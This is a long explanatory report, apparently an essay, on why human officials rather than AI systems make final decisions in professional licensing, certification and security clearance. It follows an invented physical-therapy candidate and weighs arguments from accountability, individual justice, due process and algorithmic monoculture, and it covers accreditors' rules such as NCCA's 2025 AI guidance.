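# Human final decisions in high-stakes certification: why people, not AI systems, decide who is fit for roles that affect others' safety and rights

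## What a certification decision is and where software enters it

A certification decision is a formal finding that a named person does or does not meet the requirements for a role. State boards make these decisions about nurses and architects, professional bodies make them about specialist doctors and crane operators, and governments make them about people seeking access to classified information. Many of these organisations now use software to help, and many also require a person to make the final decision. The effect of this requirement depends a good deal on what the software has done before the person opens the file.

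A licence is a government's permission to do work that is illegal without it. A certificate is usually voluntary and usually shows that someone has met a standard above the minimum. For instance, any licensed doctor may practise medicine, but only a doctor who has passed a specialty board's exams may use the title of board-certified plastic surgeon. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, warn that the line is blurry. Where teachers need a certificate to teach, it is effectively a licence. They cite estimates that the United States licenses more than 1,100 occupations, covering about 30% of workers.

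A security clearance is a government's permission to see classified information. An official called an adjudicator weighs a person's background investigation and decides whether they are eligible. The decision depends mostly on trustworthiness and very little on skill.

All of these exist because the people at risk can't check for themselves. A patient has no good way to tell a competent surgeon from an incompetent one before the operation, and often can't afterwards either. Margolis and colleagues write that licensing is usually justified on the ground that bad work could do lasting harm and the market may not weed it out when customers can't recognise it. A security clearance protects people who will never meet the official entrusted with the secrets. Certification also has an older, more self-interested motive. Medieval guilds restricted entry largely to control their trade, and critics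 suspect modern boards of doing the same. Courts sometimes agree with the critics. A court in Utah found that African hair braiding fell outside the public-protection role of the state's cosmetology board, and let a braider work without a licence.

### One candidate's path to a licence

Maren Holt, an invented candidate, has just finished a physical therapy degree and wants a licence in a US state. She is about to enter a certification process. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the final draft of the revised international standard on certifying people, defines this process as the activities by which a body determines that a person fulfils its requirements.

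Maren first has to show that she is eligible. She sends in her transcript, proof of identity and answers to questions about her past, and somebody checks them. Software has handled the clerical part of this for years. In 2021 Wisconsin's licensing department, which covers more than 240 occupations, turned to an AI platform to automate data entry and show where applications were getting stuck, according to Route Fifty's *Wisconsin looks to AI, cloud to improve professional licensing process* (2021). That kind of tool doesn't judge anyone's fitness, but one that read Maren's disclosure of an old conviction and recommended refusal would, even though it would be used at the same stage.

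The exam questions were written before she applied. The Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy (FSBPT) runs the national exam, and volunteers licensed in the field write its questions. A language model can do parts of this work. FSBPT's *Next-Gen Credentialing AI, Human Oversight, and Content Creation* suggests that an expert write the question and the right answer, then have a model propose the wrong options or the explanation, or sort the question by diagnosis. The Bar Examiner's *Letter from the Chair* similarly describes a hypothetical ten-stage drafting process in which AI speeds up the first two or three stages. The American Board of Radiology is stricter. In *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards*, its leaders Kaufman, Canon and Wagner (2026) prohibit generative AI from producing any exam content, including images.

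A psychometrician, a specialist in whether tests measure what they claim to and how consistently, also has to find out how hard each question is, normally by trying new questions out on real candidates. Using a model's estimates instead would save time, but they aren't very good yet. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' difficulty labels with real results on a large reading and writing test. The best performer, GPT-4.1, reached an agreement score of 0.578, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. All the language models had trouble labeling the hard questions, and the more advanced GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. This makes some sense, since a model that can answer every question easily is a poor guide to what a new graduate finds hard. Results might differ for a physical therapy exam. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical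 Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) asks models to rate medical questions and compare them in pairs, and also takes a less direct approach, having them answer the questions and using their answers as another signal of difficulty.

On test day, a proctor checks Maren's identity and watches for cheating. Center for Assessment (2026) lists scheduling, proctoring, monitoring and accessibility tools as areas AI can support during a test. Monitoring can lead to a cancelled score, which hurts a candidate about as much as a failing one. Margolis and colleagues recount a 2007 case in which a testing company cancelled a would-be school principal's score after a proctor reported that she had kept writing when time was called. She lost in court, partly because she couldn't show that the proctor had any motive to lie. If an algorithm had flagged her instead, motive would have been irrelevant, and she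 would have had to challenge the algorithm's error rate.

Computers score multiple-choice exams by counting correct answers. NABP, the association of US pharmacy boards, says it scores its exams by rules set in advance and sends the results to state boards and others. Essays and other open-ended answers require judgement, so trained people have traditionally marked them. The Center for Assessment notes that language models now supplement older automated systems for scoring these answers.

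The cut score separates passing from failing. In licensing, the most common way to set it is a family of methods named after the psychometrician William Angoff. Each member of a panel of practitioners estimates, for every question on the exam, the probability that a barely qualified candidate would answer it correctly. The sum of one panellist's estimates is the score she would expect from such a candidate, and the average of these sums across the panel is the recommended cut score. If the estimates on a 200-question exam average 0.65, the recommended cut score is 130 correct answers. A governing group can then accept or change that number.

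Panellists find the task hard, and those who got their own licences long ago may expect too much of beginners. Margolis and colleagues point out that experienced practitioners on a panel may also prefer a high bar because it limits competition, while educators may prefer a low one because their students' results reflect on them. They also cite a 1989 finding that licensing bodies often lowered cut scores when practitioners were in short supply, which professional standards forbid. Software can help by showing a panel how many candidates would fail at the score it is considering. It could in principle supply the probability estimates too, though these require the sense of difficulty that the models above lack. But how much competence is enough cannot be calculated. FSBPT calls the passing score a policy decision that must protect the public from incompetent practitioners without shutting out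 people who know what they need to know.

Suppose the cut score on a licensing exam is 130 and Maren gets 127. She fails, and nobody at the board deliberates about her. Had she passed, the board would still have checked the rest of her file, because licensing authorities look at more than the exam. Either way, the process ends in a final determination, the decision that takes legal or practical effect and leaves only an appeal or a new application. If Maren appeals, software could recount her answers or draft the board's reply, but a recount under the same rule will almost always give 127 again. She has a better chance if she can show a problem with how the exam was administered, such as a fire alarm or a refused request for extra time.

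She passes on her second attempt. Six years later a patient complains about her, and the board has to decide whether to suspend or withdraw her licence. Kingsley Napley, a law firm that advises regulators, suggests that a chatbot could be a complainant's first point of contact and explain which complaints the regulator handles. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees Britain's health regulators, is asking whether AI could help clear backlogs of disciplinary cases, and describes the work as early-stage.

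A small proportion of health practitioners accounts for up to half of claims, according to the 2023 review *Risk identification and prediction of complaints and misconduct against health practitioners*. In *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, Spittal, Bismark and Studdert (2019) used Australian records from 2011 to 2016, covering 715,415 practitioners in 14 professions, to build an algorithm that identifies those most likely to attract complaints. A regulator could use the result to offer someone early help or to decide whom to investigate. The second use is closer to an adverse decision (a refusal, failure, suspension or withdrawal).

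### When software helps and when it decides

Software plays an assistive role when it supplies information, a score or a recommendation to a person who makes the decision and can depart from that output. It plays a determinative role when its output settles the result, either formally or because nobody departs from it.

The same tool can be either. Suppose a board buys software that reads applicants' criminal-record disclosures and labels each application "approve" or "refuse". In its first month forty applications come back labelled "refuse". The reviewer reads all forty files and licenses six of the applicants anyway. A year later a new reviewer, with three times the caseload, gets another forty and signs every refusal without opening a file. The software hasn't changed, and neither has the board's written rule that a person decides. But the use was assistive in the first year and is determinative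 in the second. (Forty agreements alone wouldn't prove this, since the tool might have been right forty times. What matters is whether the reviewer would have caught a wrong one.)

The second reviewer's work is nominal review, which is review by a person who lacks the time, information, authority or inclination to change the result. Even a reviewer who opens the files can have a related problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Psychologists have studied this bias in experiments.

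Software can also determine the outcome of a case well before a person signs the certificate. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Certification Programs* (2025), from the National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA), which accredits certification programmes, reproduces a list of "essential certification decisions" that includes eligibility standards, the development and scoring of exams, discipline, and the choice of subject experts. On that broad view, the person who signs the certificate makes only one of the decisions that matter.

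Whether determinative software is objectionable depends largely on where its behaviour comes from. When a computer fails Maren because 127 is less than 130, it applies a fixed rule that people wrote and argued over before she took the exam. Anyone can check the result by hand, and if the rule is bad, the people who wrote it are to blame.

A learned model gets its behaviour from data instead. Spittal and colleagues built a simple one from the statistical pattern in complaint records, and a statistician can still write out its formula. With a language model that marks essays, nobody wrote the rule it follows and nobody can fully work it out afterwards, so a board can only learn how well it marks by comparing its marks with those of good human markers over many essays. Policies don't always distinguish learned models from software that follows written rules. Kaufman and colleagues want score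 determinations and certification decisions to stay within "the sphere of human responsibility". A computer counting right answers surely fits that, but it is harder to say whether a learned model does, with a named person answerable for its mistakes.

Boards must also decide how many cases a person sees. With a human in the loop, a person must act on each case before the result takes effect. Human oversight is a wider term that includes arrangements where people monitor, audit or can stop a system without necessarily seeing each case. The difference matters most to the individual candidate. If a model marks 10,000 candidates' essays and gets pass or fail wrong on 1% of them, 100 candidates get the wrong result. An audit of 200 randomly chosen essays would find about two of these errors. This helps the board estimate the model's accuracy, but the other 98 candidates keep their wrong results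 unless the board responds by re-marking every essay.

### Certifying the unfit and refusing the fit

Every exam measures ability with some error, so the board can certify someone whose real ability is below the standard or refuse someone whose real ability meets it. Both mistakes are common near the cut score, and the board can't tell which candidates it has misjudged. Margolis and colleagues write that society bears the harm from the first mistake and the test taker from the second. This explains why many people would rather fail a competent doctor than pass an incompetent one, though a wrongful refusal also leaves the public with one fewer practitioner.

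Raising the cut score means fewer unfit candidates pass but more fit ones fail, and only better measurement reduces both errors. Allowing retakes has the opposite effect, letting nearly all fit candidates pass along with a fair number of unfit ones. For example, a candidate slightly below the standard might have a 20% chance of passing on any one day. If the sittings are independent, three attempts give that candidate about a 49% chance of a licence. A competent candidate with an 80% chance each time has a more than 99% chance of passing within three attempts.

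The two mistakes also come to light differently. Complaints may eventually expose an unfit practitioner, but no record can show how a wrongly refused candidate would have done, because people who fail a licensing exam never get to practise. Any model trained on practitioners' records lacks this information too. Maren, however, knows that she failed and has every reason to appeal, while a candidate who passes has none.

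## Why a person should decide: the arguments and the replies

The simplest argument for having a person decide whether Maren gets her licence is that a person would make fewer mistakes. This is already false for some decisions, and it becomes less true as software improves, so people who defend human decisions usually give other reasons as well. A board that relies only on accuracy may have to drop its rule that a person must decide when a better model comes out.

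### Someone must answer for the decision

The argument from accountability goes roughly like this:

1. When a decision can end a career or put patients at risk, someone must be able to explain it, put it right and take the blame if it was careless.
2. Software can't take blame.
3. So a person must make the decision.

In a 2025 talk, four specialists in assessment and physical therapy education argued that AI systems lack moral agency and cannot answer for their errors, so people are responsible if an AI recommendation leads to harm. FSBPT published an article based on the talk, but it isn't a formal position of the state boards.

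Pope Leo XIV applies the same idea far more widely. His first encyclical, the Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), warns against letting an algorithm select "who is worthy or not" when nobody bears responsibility for that judgement. It adds that exclusion is harder to object to when it looks neutral. In October 2026 he told AI researchers that legal personhood for AI systems would risk obscuring human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*. He also said that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, which is a weaker requirement than having a human in the loop.

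The third step of the argument doesn't quite follow from the first two. A hospital is responsible for a faulty scanner even though no doctor took the bad reading. Similarly, the members of a licensing board could be responsible for choosing a bad model, and compensate the people it wrongly refused, without deciding those cases themselves. Leo's encyclical is compatible with this, since it calls for clear responsibility at every stage, from the designers of a system to the people who rely on it.

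Putting a person at the end of the process also carries a danger. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even when that operator had little control. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

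One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and the stall warning came back whenever someone made the right correction. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Elish points out that a US aviation rule makes the pilot in command the "final authority" over the aircraft, and that the rule stayed the same for decades while automation took over most of the flying.

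A board's rule that a person makes the final determination can work like the aviation rule. The reviewer with the tripled caseload signed forty refusals without opening a file. If one of those applicants sues, the reviewer's name is on the letter, while the roles of the manager who set the caseload and the vendor who sold the software are much harder to see.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went mostly to the manufacturer. Apart from patients' reports of pain, the technicians had no way to know that anything was wrong. People seem readier to blame an operator who appears to have had a chance to step in, and a signature on a refusal gives that appearance. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's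 control, and proposes that the law assign responsibility according to how each arrangement actually works.

None of this refutes the argument from accountability, and Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people responsible, since machines can't answer to society in the same way. But the person who answers for a decision needs the time, information and authority to change it, because otherwise the board has little more than someone to blame.

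### What is particular to the case

Suppose an applicant for a nursing licence has a drug conviction from when she was nineteen. She sends a letter saying the drugs belonged to her brother, and a court record that partly supports her. A model that uses only the type and date of a conviction will treat her like everyone else with the same conviction.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human judgement on this ground. His idea of individual justice is that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. As an argument for human decisions, it has these premises:

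1. Rules and statistical models treat people alike when they share the recorded features.
2. People differ in ways that nobody thought to record.
3. Justice sometimes requires noticing those differences, and only human judgement can do this properly.

The conclusion is that a person must be available to look at the case. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Binns traces this idea to Aristotle, who held that no general statement will be right about some aspects of human behaviour. German lawyers call the resulting ideal *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

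The usual reply starts with the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared the predictions of trained clinicians with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as who would reoffend or respond to treatment. The formulas did as well or better in almost every study he could find. Much of their advantage came from producing the same answer from the same facts every time, while clinicians weighed the facts differently from one day to the next.

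Meehl also supplied the best example for the other side. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. If you then learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. The nurse's letter could be the same kind of evidence. But people who may override a formula tend to find such exceptions too often. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites a study in which probation officers' overrides made a risk assessment tool less accurate overall, and a second study, of officers in the US federal system, with a similar result.

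Human judgement can also be less individual than it looks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a handful of cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A defendant who expects a judge to weigh everything about him may be getting something close to a short checklist. Judges also differ in how they use their discretion. In 2005 the US Supreme Court changed the federal sentencing guidelines from binding to advisory. Huq reports that differences between judges then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and that by one estimate drawing a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

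Binns anticipates this problem. He accepts that individual justice must coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that uneven access to human judgement can itself be unfair. An applicant with a lawyer will probably find it easier to get a person to read the file.

The evidence since Meehl concerns predictions that researchers could later check, which limits how far it applies to certification. Boards can't check their refusals in this way, and no outcome could show whether a conviction at nineteen *ought* to count against someone at thirty. However, a language model can read a letter, unlike the formulas Meehl studied, and this weakens the claim that only a person can take in unexpected facts.

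Another version of the argument doesn't depend on who predicts better. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argues that predictive criminal justice violates a right to be treated as an individual, a deeper wrong that concerns about accuracy and fairness miss. She argues that punishing people on a prediction is incompatible with negative retributivism, the view that nobody should be punished more than they deserve. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive algorithms draw their authority from facts about populations, while law is committed to looking closely at the person. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply to those who cite human failings as a reason to automate. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that a comparison of human and AI flaws leaves out.

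This version applies to some certification decisions far more than others. If Maren fails an exam, she fails on her own answers. But suppose a board suspended her because a model predicted complaints from the records of other therapists with her age, workload and speciality, although nobody had ever complained about her. She would have a serious grievance even if the model's forecasts were excellent. The argument is therefore a strong objection to disciplining people with a complaint-prediction tool, but it hardly applies to scoring an exam by computer.

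### A hearing and reasons

In the United States, the constitutional principle of due process generally requires the government to tell people why it is taking away something important and to let them respond. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems were eroding this protection. People lost benefits without learning why, and programmers changed the rules, often by accident, when they translated policy into code. Her argument can be extended to require a person's involvement. If the state owes Maren a hearing and reasons before it takes away her livelihood, and a program can provide neither, a person must take part.

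Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. One conscientious official looked into the result and found the error. Taylor knew the information was wrong, but she needed someone who could listen and had the power to act on what she said.

But Taylor's case supports giving people a good appeal, which is different from having a person make the first decision. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. The choice is partly about how to use reviewers' time. Suppose a board refuses 1,000 applicants a year. An official could spend two minutes on each refusal before it goes out, which would take about 33 hours. Or the software could send the refusals with a full explanation, and each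 of the 60 people who appeal could have half an hour with an official who can reverse the result, which would take 30 hours. An applicant in Taylor's position would be much better off under the second system, because an official is unlikely to discover in two minutes that a record in the file is false.

The second board is worse for people who don't appeal, perhaps because they can't afford to or because they conclude from the refusal letter that they had no chance. People who do appeal lose income while they wait, unless the board suspends its refusals during appeals. And a hearing can't help when the law has already settled which facts count, so Maren's reasons for wanting to be a physical therapist won't change a failing score.

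Software can now write the reasons for a decision, which raises a further difficulty. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for appeals over unemployment benefits. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then drafts a ruling. A human referee signs the draft if they agree with it and revises it if they don't, and the state agency investigates any discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

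Under this plan every claimant gets a hearing, written reasons and a human signature. But five minutes is hardly enough to read a transcript, and only disagreement triggers an investigation, so a busy referee has an incentive to sign. The written reasons then show why a ruling *could* be right, but not that anyone weighed the claimant's evidence. Human officials also decide first and find reasons afterwards, and Huq thinks human minds are roughly as opaque as machine-learning systems. Still, a claimant can ask an official who wrote her own ruling what she thought of a particular witness and expect an answer based on her own deliberation.

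### Judges who could be judged

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect arguments based on machine error to weaken over time, so they look for one that would hold even if machines made no errors. Their article *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* starts from equality between citizens. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement. A juror can convict a defendant partly because she could one day be a defendant, and knowing this should make her take the decision seriously. On their argument, a machine shouldn't serve on a jury because it can never be a defendant. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they conclude that some kinds of robotic judging should not occur.

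Licensing boards fit this description better than many courts do. A physical therapist who votes to suspend Maren holds the same licence and could face the same hearing. She also knows what it is like to treat thirty patients in a day and write up the notes at midnight. But the board's public members have no licence to lose, so on a strict reading they shouldn't judge Maren either. That seems wrong, because boards include them to stop the profession from protecting its own.

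The board members who could most easily trade places with an applicant are also her future competitors, which can make them less sympathetic, as the history of the guilds suggests. Any board member may also one day be the patient of a therapist the board has licensed. Imagining themselves as that patient makes board members stricter, which counters the leniency that comes from imagining themselves as the applicant.

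Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also have to explain why people accept a computer marking a multiple-choice exam. The natural answer, which seems right, is that the computer merely applies the judgement of people who once sat the exam themselves. But if people can judge in advance by writing a rule, then role reversal is an objection to learned models, whose rules nobody wrote, and much less to automation in general.

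### One mistake repeated everywhere

If every board uses the same model, they all make the same mistakes, so a second board's opinion won't correct the first's. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In a 2021 paper, they modelled firms choosing among job applicants and showed that the firms can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

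This supports human decisions only if human reviewers err in different ways from each other. Suppose a competent candidate can apply to five certification bodies, each of which wrongly refuses 10% of competent candidates. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is one in 100,000. If all five use the same model with the same data, it is one in ten, and about 1,000 of every 10,000 competent candidates would be refused by every body. A shared model that wrongly refuses only 2% would still leave 200 refused by all five.

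The effect reverses for unfit candidates. If each of the five bodies wrongly certifies 10% of them and the errors are independent, an unfit candidate who tries all five has about a 41% chance of getting at least one certificate. With one shared model, the chance stays at 10%. So a shared model is worst for competent people who get refused, but it can protect the public from unfit candidates who apply to several bodies. Which effect matters more depends on whether a certificate from one body is enough to practise widely.

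A board could also get independent errors by using several different models or by assessing some candidates in a different way. Human reviewers add independence only if they form a view before they see the software's output. Five reviewers who each approve what the same model recommends will all repeat its mistakes. A national licensing exam with one cut score is already a monoculture, which the profession accepts because it wants one standard. One advantage of a shared mistake is that someone who finds it can correct it everywhere at once.

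### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, has written the most thorough attack on a right to a human decision. The best-known legal version of such a right is in the European Union's data protection law, and Shany (2023) treats it as a candidate for a new human right. Huq points out that people choose the data, features and goal of every machine-learning system, so every decision already involves people. For the right to add anything, he argues, it must require a person to act *after* the software has classified a particular individual. He considers only decisions that software can plausibly make, where there are many similar cases and plenty of past data. He examines four possible grounds for the right and rejects each one.

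Huq first considers accuracy. Under American law, people are entitled to a process that keeps errors across all cases at an acceptable level, not to a correct result in every case, and software usually makes fewer errors than people on suitable tasks. Huq agrees that it is a serious problem if those errors fall more heavily on one race or sex. But going back to people doesn't solve it, because human errors can be just as unequal and there may be more of them.

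Huq next considers the interests of the person judged. Some people value taking part even if it doesn't change the outcome, and many feel that a human decision respects their dignity. Huq replies that there is little dignity in being judged in a few minutes by a powerful stranger who may simply dislike you, and that a machine at least doesn't show contempt. Others may want a human to decide because they hope for mercy, but by definition nobody has a right to mercy.

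Huq takes the argument about having a chance to give reasons more seriously, since that chance is what saved Catherine Taylor. His main objection is that extra process can do harm, for which he borrows the phrase "undue process." A reviewer who corrects some mistakes will also introduce others. Huq doesn't think that letting only refused people ask for a human would easily fix this, because for every Catherine Taylor there may be what he calls an Elizabeth Taylor, who was rightly refused and appeals with a good story.

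A hypothetical example shows what his objection depends on. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 are unfit and 100 are fit. On appeal, a reviewer reverses 70% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones.

| Who appeals | Fit applicants restored | Unfit applicants licensed | Wrong results among the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Everybody | 70 | 90 | 120 |
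| Half of each group | 35 | 45 | 110 |
| 80% of the fit, 20% of the unfit | 56 | 18 | 62 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but appeals make the results worse overall if fit and unfit people appeal at the same rate, and much better if fit people appeal far more often. Huq expects money, education and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. He may be right, but this is a guess that boards could test by checking appeals against evidence that comes to light later. Boards could also make appealing easy for anyone with a simple factual correction.

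The table counts both mistakes equally. A board that worries more about unfit practitioners would like the middle rows even less. If people review only the software's refusals, they can never catch an unfit person it approved, and they can only add to the number of people licensed. A board trying to protect the public would want people to check approvals too, so reviewing only refusals needs another justification, such as fairness to the person who stands to lose a career.

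Huq has two more objections to review by appeal. When the law fixes the relevant facts in advance, nothing new that an applicant says can matter. And if the software keeps missing a relevant fact, it is better to fix the software for everyone. Correcting decisions for the few people who complain may even delay that fix.

The third possible ground is that the state should always act on reasons and on evidence about the individual. Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons, and that designers build reasons into an algorithm when they choose what it should measure. He partly concedes the point about individual evidence. He accepts statistics for predictions but thinks they work badly for assigning blame, because penalties based on them don't deter. If the board suspends therapists for fitting a profile, a therapist gains nothing by behaving well. Huq says this loss of deterrence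 is the state's, so the individual can't complain of it. This looks like the weakest step in his case, because a therapist who did everything right and was suspended anyway surely has a complaint of her own.

Huq's last group of grounds concerns wider effects. Requiring a person to decide slows the state down, which can be good when the state is doing something dangerous. It may also limit the power of large organisations, guard against automation bias, and give someone a chance to notice that an old rule no longer makes sense. Huq has some sympathy with all of these grounds, but he doubts that scattered individuals exercising a personal right would achieve any of these effects. He prefers audits and direct limits on power.

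Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human one. The machine would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and satisfy the law on due process, privacy and equality. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese reads this as a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, and suggests that the public may eventually demand AI decisions from government.

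Huq's case is strong within its limits, but they exclude much of certification. He rules out machine decisions where past data are missing or misleading, where nobody can define what to predict, and where the question is partly moral. Boards have no data on how refused candidates would have practised and no agreed measure of good character. Deciding how much competence is enough, or whether a past offence should still count, is partly a moral choice. His argument therefore applies fairly well to exam marking and complaint forecasts, but poorly to contested disciplinary cases. Huq wrote in 2020, before language models could read a character reference and argue both sides of it. That ability extends what software can do with these cases, but it doesn't settle which moral standard a board should apply.

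He is also arguing against a right that individuals could enforce, so a board could accept his whole argument and still reserve final determinations for people as a matter of policy.

### What the person is there to do

Requiring a person to make the final decision does not specify what that person is supposed to contribute. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the headings of old lists that divided work into what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they see that a machine does something badly, add a person who does it well, and expect to get the strengths of both. But the combination has weaknesses of its own, which the Air France 447 crash illustrates and psychologists have measured in experiments.

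Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the human's role, and then to regulate the whole arrangement so that a person could succeed in that role. They distinguish nine roles. The examples in the last column apply them to a licensing board.

| Role | What the person contributes | At a licensing board |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches errors, bias and unusual cases | Notices that a conviction belongs to another applicant with the same name |
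| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system in an emergency | Halts results when scores suddenly collapse at one test centre |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons that make the decision legitimate | Writes an explanation of why an old offence still matters |
| Dignitary | Protects the dignity of the person affected | Meets a practitioner face to face before suspending her |
| Accountability | Bears responsibility or liability | Signs the refusal and defends it in court |
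| Stand-in | Represents human values, or shows that someone has acted | Sits on the panel so that a human has taken part |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Makes mass suspensions impossible in an afternoon |
| "Warm body" | Keeps people in the work | Preserves the jobs of trained examiners |
| Interface | Connects the system with the people who use it | Explains to a candidate what her score report means |

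These jobs need different people and different working conditions. To correct errors, a reviewer needs independent information and preferably shouldn't see the software's recommendation first. An interface worker needs to know exactly what the software recommended and why. Friction takes time, which boards usually buy software to save. Someone who takes legal responsibility needs the power to refuse to sign. A stand-in needs none of these things, so a board can provide one cheaply, and people can mistake nominal review for something better.

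### Which arguments survive a more accurate machine

The argument that people can correct a model's mistakes weakens most as AI improves. If a model makes half as many mistakes, a reviewer has half as many to find but may still wrongly override it as often as before. The argument from individual justice also weakens where it relies on a person noticing what a model misses. Once software can read the nurse's letter and weigh it as well as an official would, that version of the argument no longer holds. The practical case for a hearing weakens too, because fewer refused people will have a real error to point out, though those who do will need a hearing just as much.

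The monoculture argument weakens more slowly as AI systems become more accurate. Its strength depends on how many boards share a model and whether their errors coincide, so it can remain important even when the model is accurate enough to satisfy any single board.

The argument from accountability doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, because even a very good model will sometimes ruin someone's career, and that person is owed an explanation and a remedy. But an institution can often provide both without having a person decide every case. The objection to blaming people based on statistics also doesn't depend on accuracy, and it does call for someone to look at what the individual did. However, it applies to decisions about discipline and character, not to most exam results. The role-reversal argument would apply even if the model made no errors. It is also the easiest to reject, because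 it rests entirely on a view about equality that many people who care about safe surgeons may not share.

Even the strength of these arguments depends on how accurately people decide compared with software. Suppose that having people make every final decision led a board to license five more unfit surgeons a year than the software would have. A defender of human decisions could say that fair treatment of applicants justifies the added risk to patients. That would be much harder to say at fifty a year, and the patients would have no hearing at which to object.

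## Rules of the bodies that accredit certification programmes

Accreditors influence how certification bodies settle these arguments, because many of those bodies want accreditation. An accreditor is an outside organisation that checks how a certification body writes its exams, marks them and reaches its decisions. An employer who knows nothing about cranes can't judge whether a crane operator's certificate is good evidence of skill, but can find out whether the body that issued it is accredited. An accreditor's rule about AI can therefore change the way many certification bodies work. State licensing boards such as Maren's are mostly outside this system, since their powers come from statute.

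NCCA accredits certification programmes against its own standards. The main alternative is ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. ISO publishes the standard and leaves accreditors, such as ANAB in the United States and the Standards Council of Canada (SCC), to check that bodies meet it. According to SCC's *Scope of Accreditation* (2024), the bodies it accredits include the Board of Canadian Registered Safety Professionals (BCRSP), which certifies workplace safety specialists.

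ISO (2026) published a new edition of the standard in March 2026, with its first requirements on AI. It replaces the 2012 edition (ANAB, 2026). The accreditor IAS (2026) describes a 36-month transition, so some certification bodies may work under the 2012 rules until early 2029.

### NCCA's guidance of April 2025

NCCA treats its guidance on AI as an update to the official commentary on its standards, and can hold violations of it against a programme when it decides on accreditation. Programmes must also tell NCCA how they use AI when they first apply, in their annual reports and when they renew every five years.

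The general rule is that AI can't be the final authority in any function that calls for professional judgement, ethical considerations or regulatory compliance. That covers most of what a certification body does. NCCA then goes through its standards one at a time. These parts bear most directly on who decides:

- Standard 2, on governance: a board of qualified people must oversee the programme. AI alone can't have the final say on policies or on approving certifications.
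- Standard 5, on staff: qualified people must understand what the system can and can't do, look for bias, and override its recommendations when necessary. They must audit AI-assisted decisions but may do so by sampling. Adverse decisions need a review led by a person before they become final.
- Standard 7, on policies: AI must not make the final determination in an adverse decision.
- Standard 8, on awarding certification: AI can't independently determine a candidate's status. Qualified people must review, audit and approve any AI output that contributes to the decision before anyone makes the final determination.
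- Standard 17, on passing scores: AI may suggest a change to the cut score, but it can't replace the judgement of psychometricians and other qualified people.
- Standard 18, on running the exam: AI may help to detect irregularities, but it can't end or invalidate an exam by itself, and the programme must have human proctors.
- Standard 19, on scoring: AI may produce preliminary results. The programme must tell the public about AI's role, and qualified people must audit and validate the final pass or fail decisions, though they needn't review every score.

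In this report's terms, NCCA wants a human in the loop for adverse decisions and, on the most natural reading, accepts human oversight for other decisions.

The duty to override in Standard 5 separates assistive from determinative use, at least on paper. But NCCA doesn't say how long a review should take, whether the reviewer should look at the evidence before seeing the recommendation, or how a programme would notice that its reviewers never override anything. The reviewer who signed forty refusals without opening a file had full authority to override the software. NCCA would presumably say this was not a "human-led review", but an accreditor who saw only the paperwork would see that a person had signed each refusal.

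NCCA exempts computer-adaptive testing, in which software chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. It also exempts three related techniques for assembling tests, on the grounds that all four follow predefined rules. This is close to the distinction between fixed rules and learned models, and it seems a sensible basis for the exemption.

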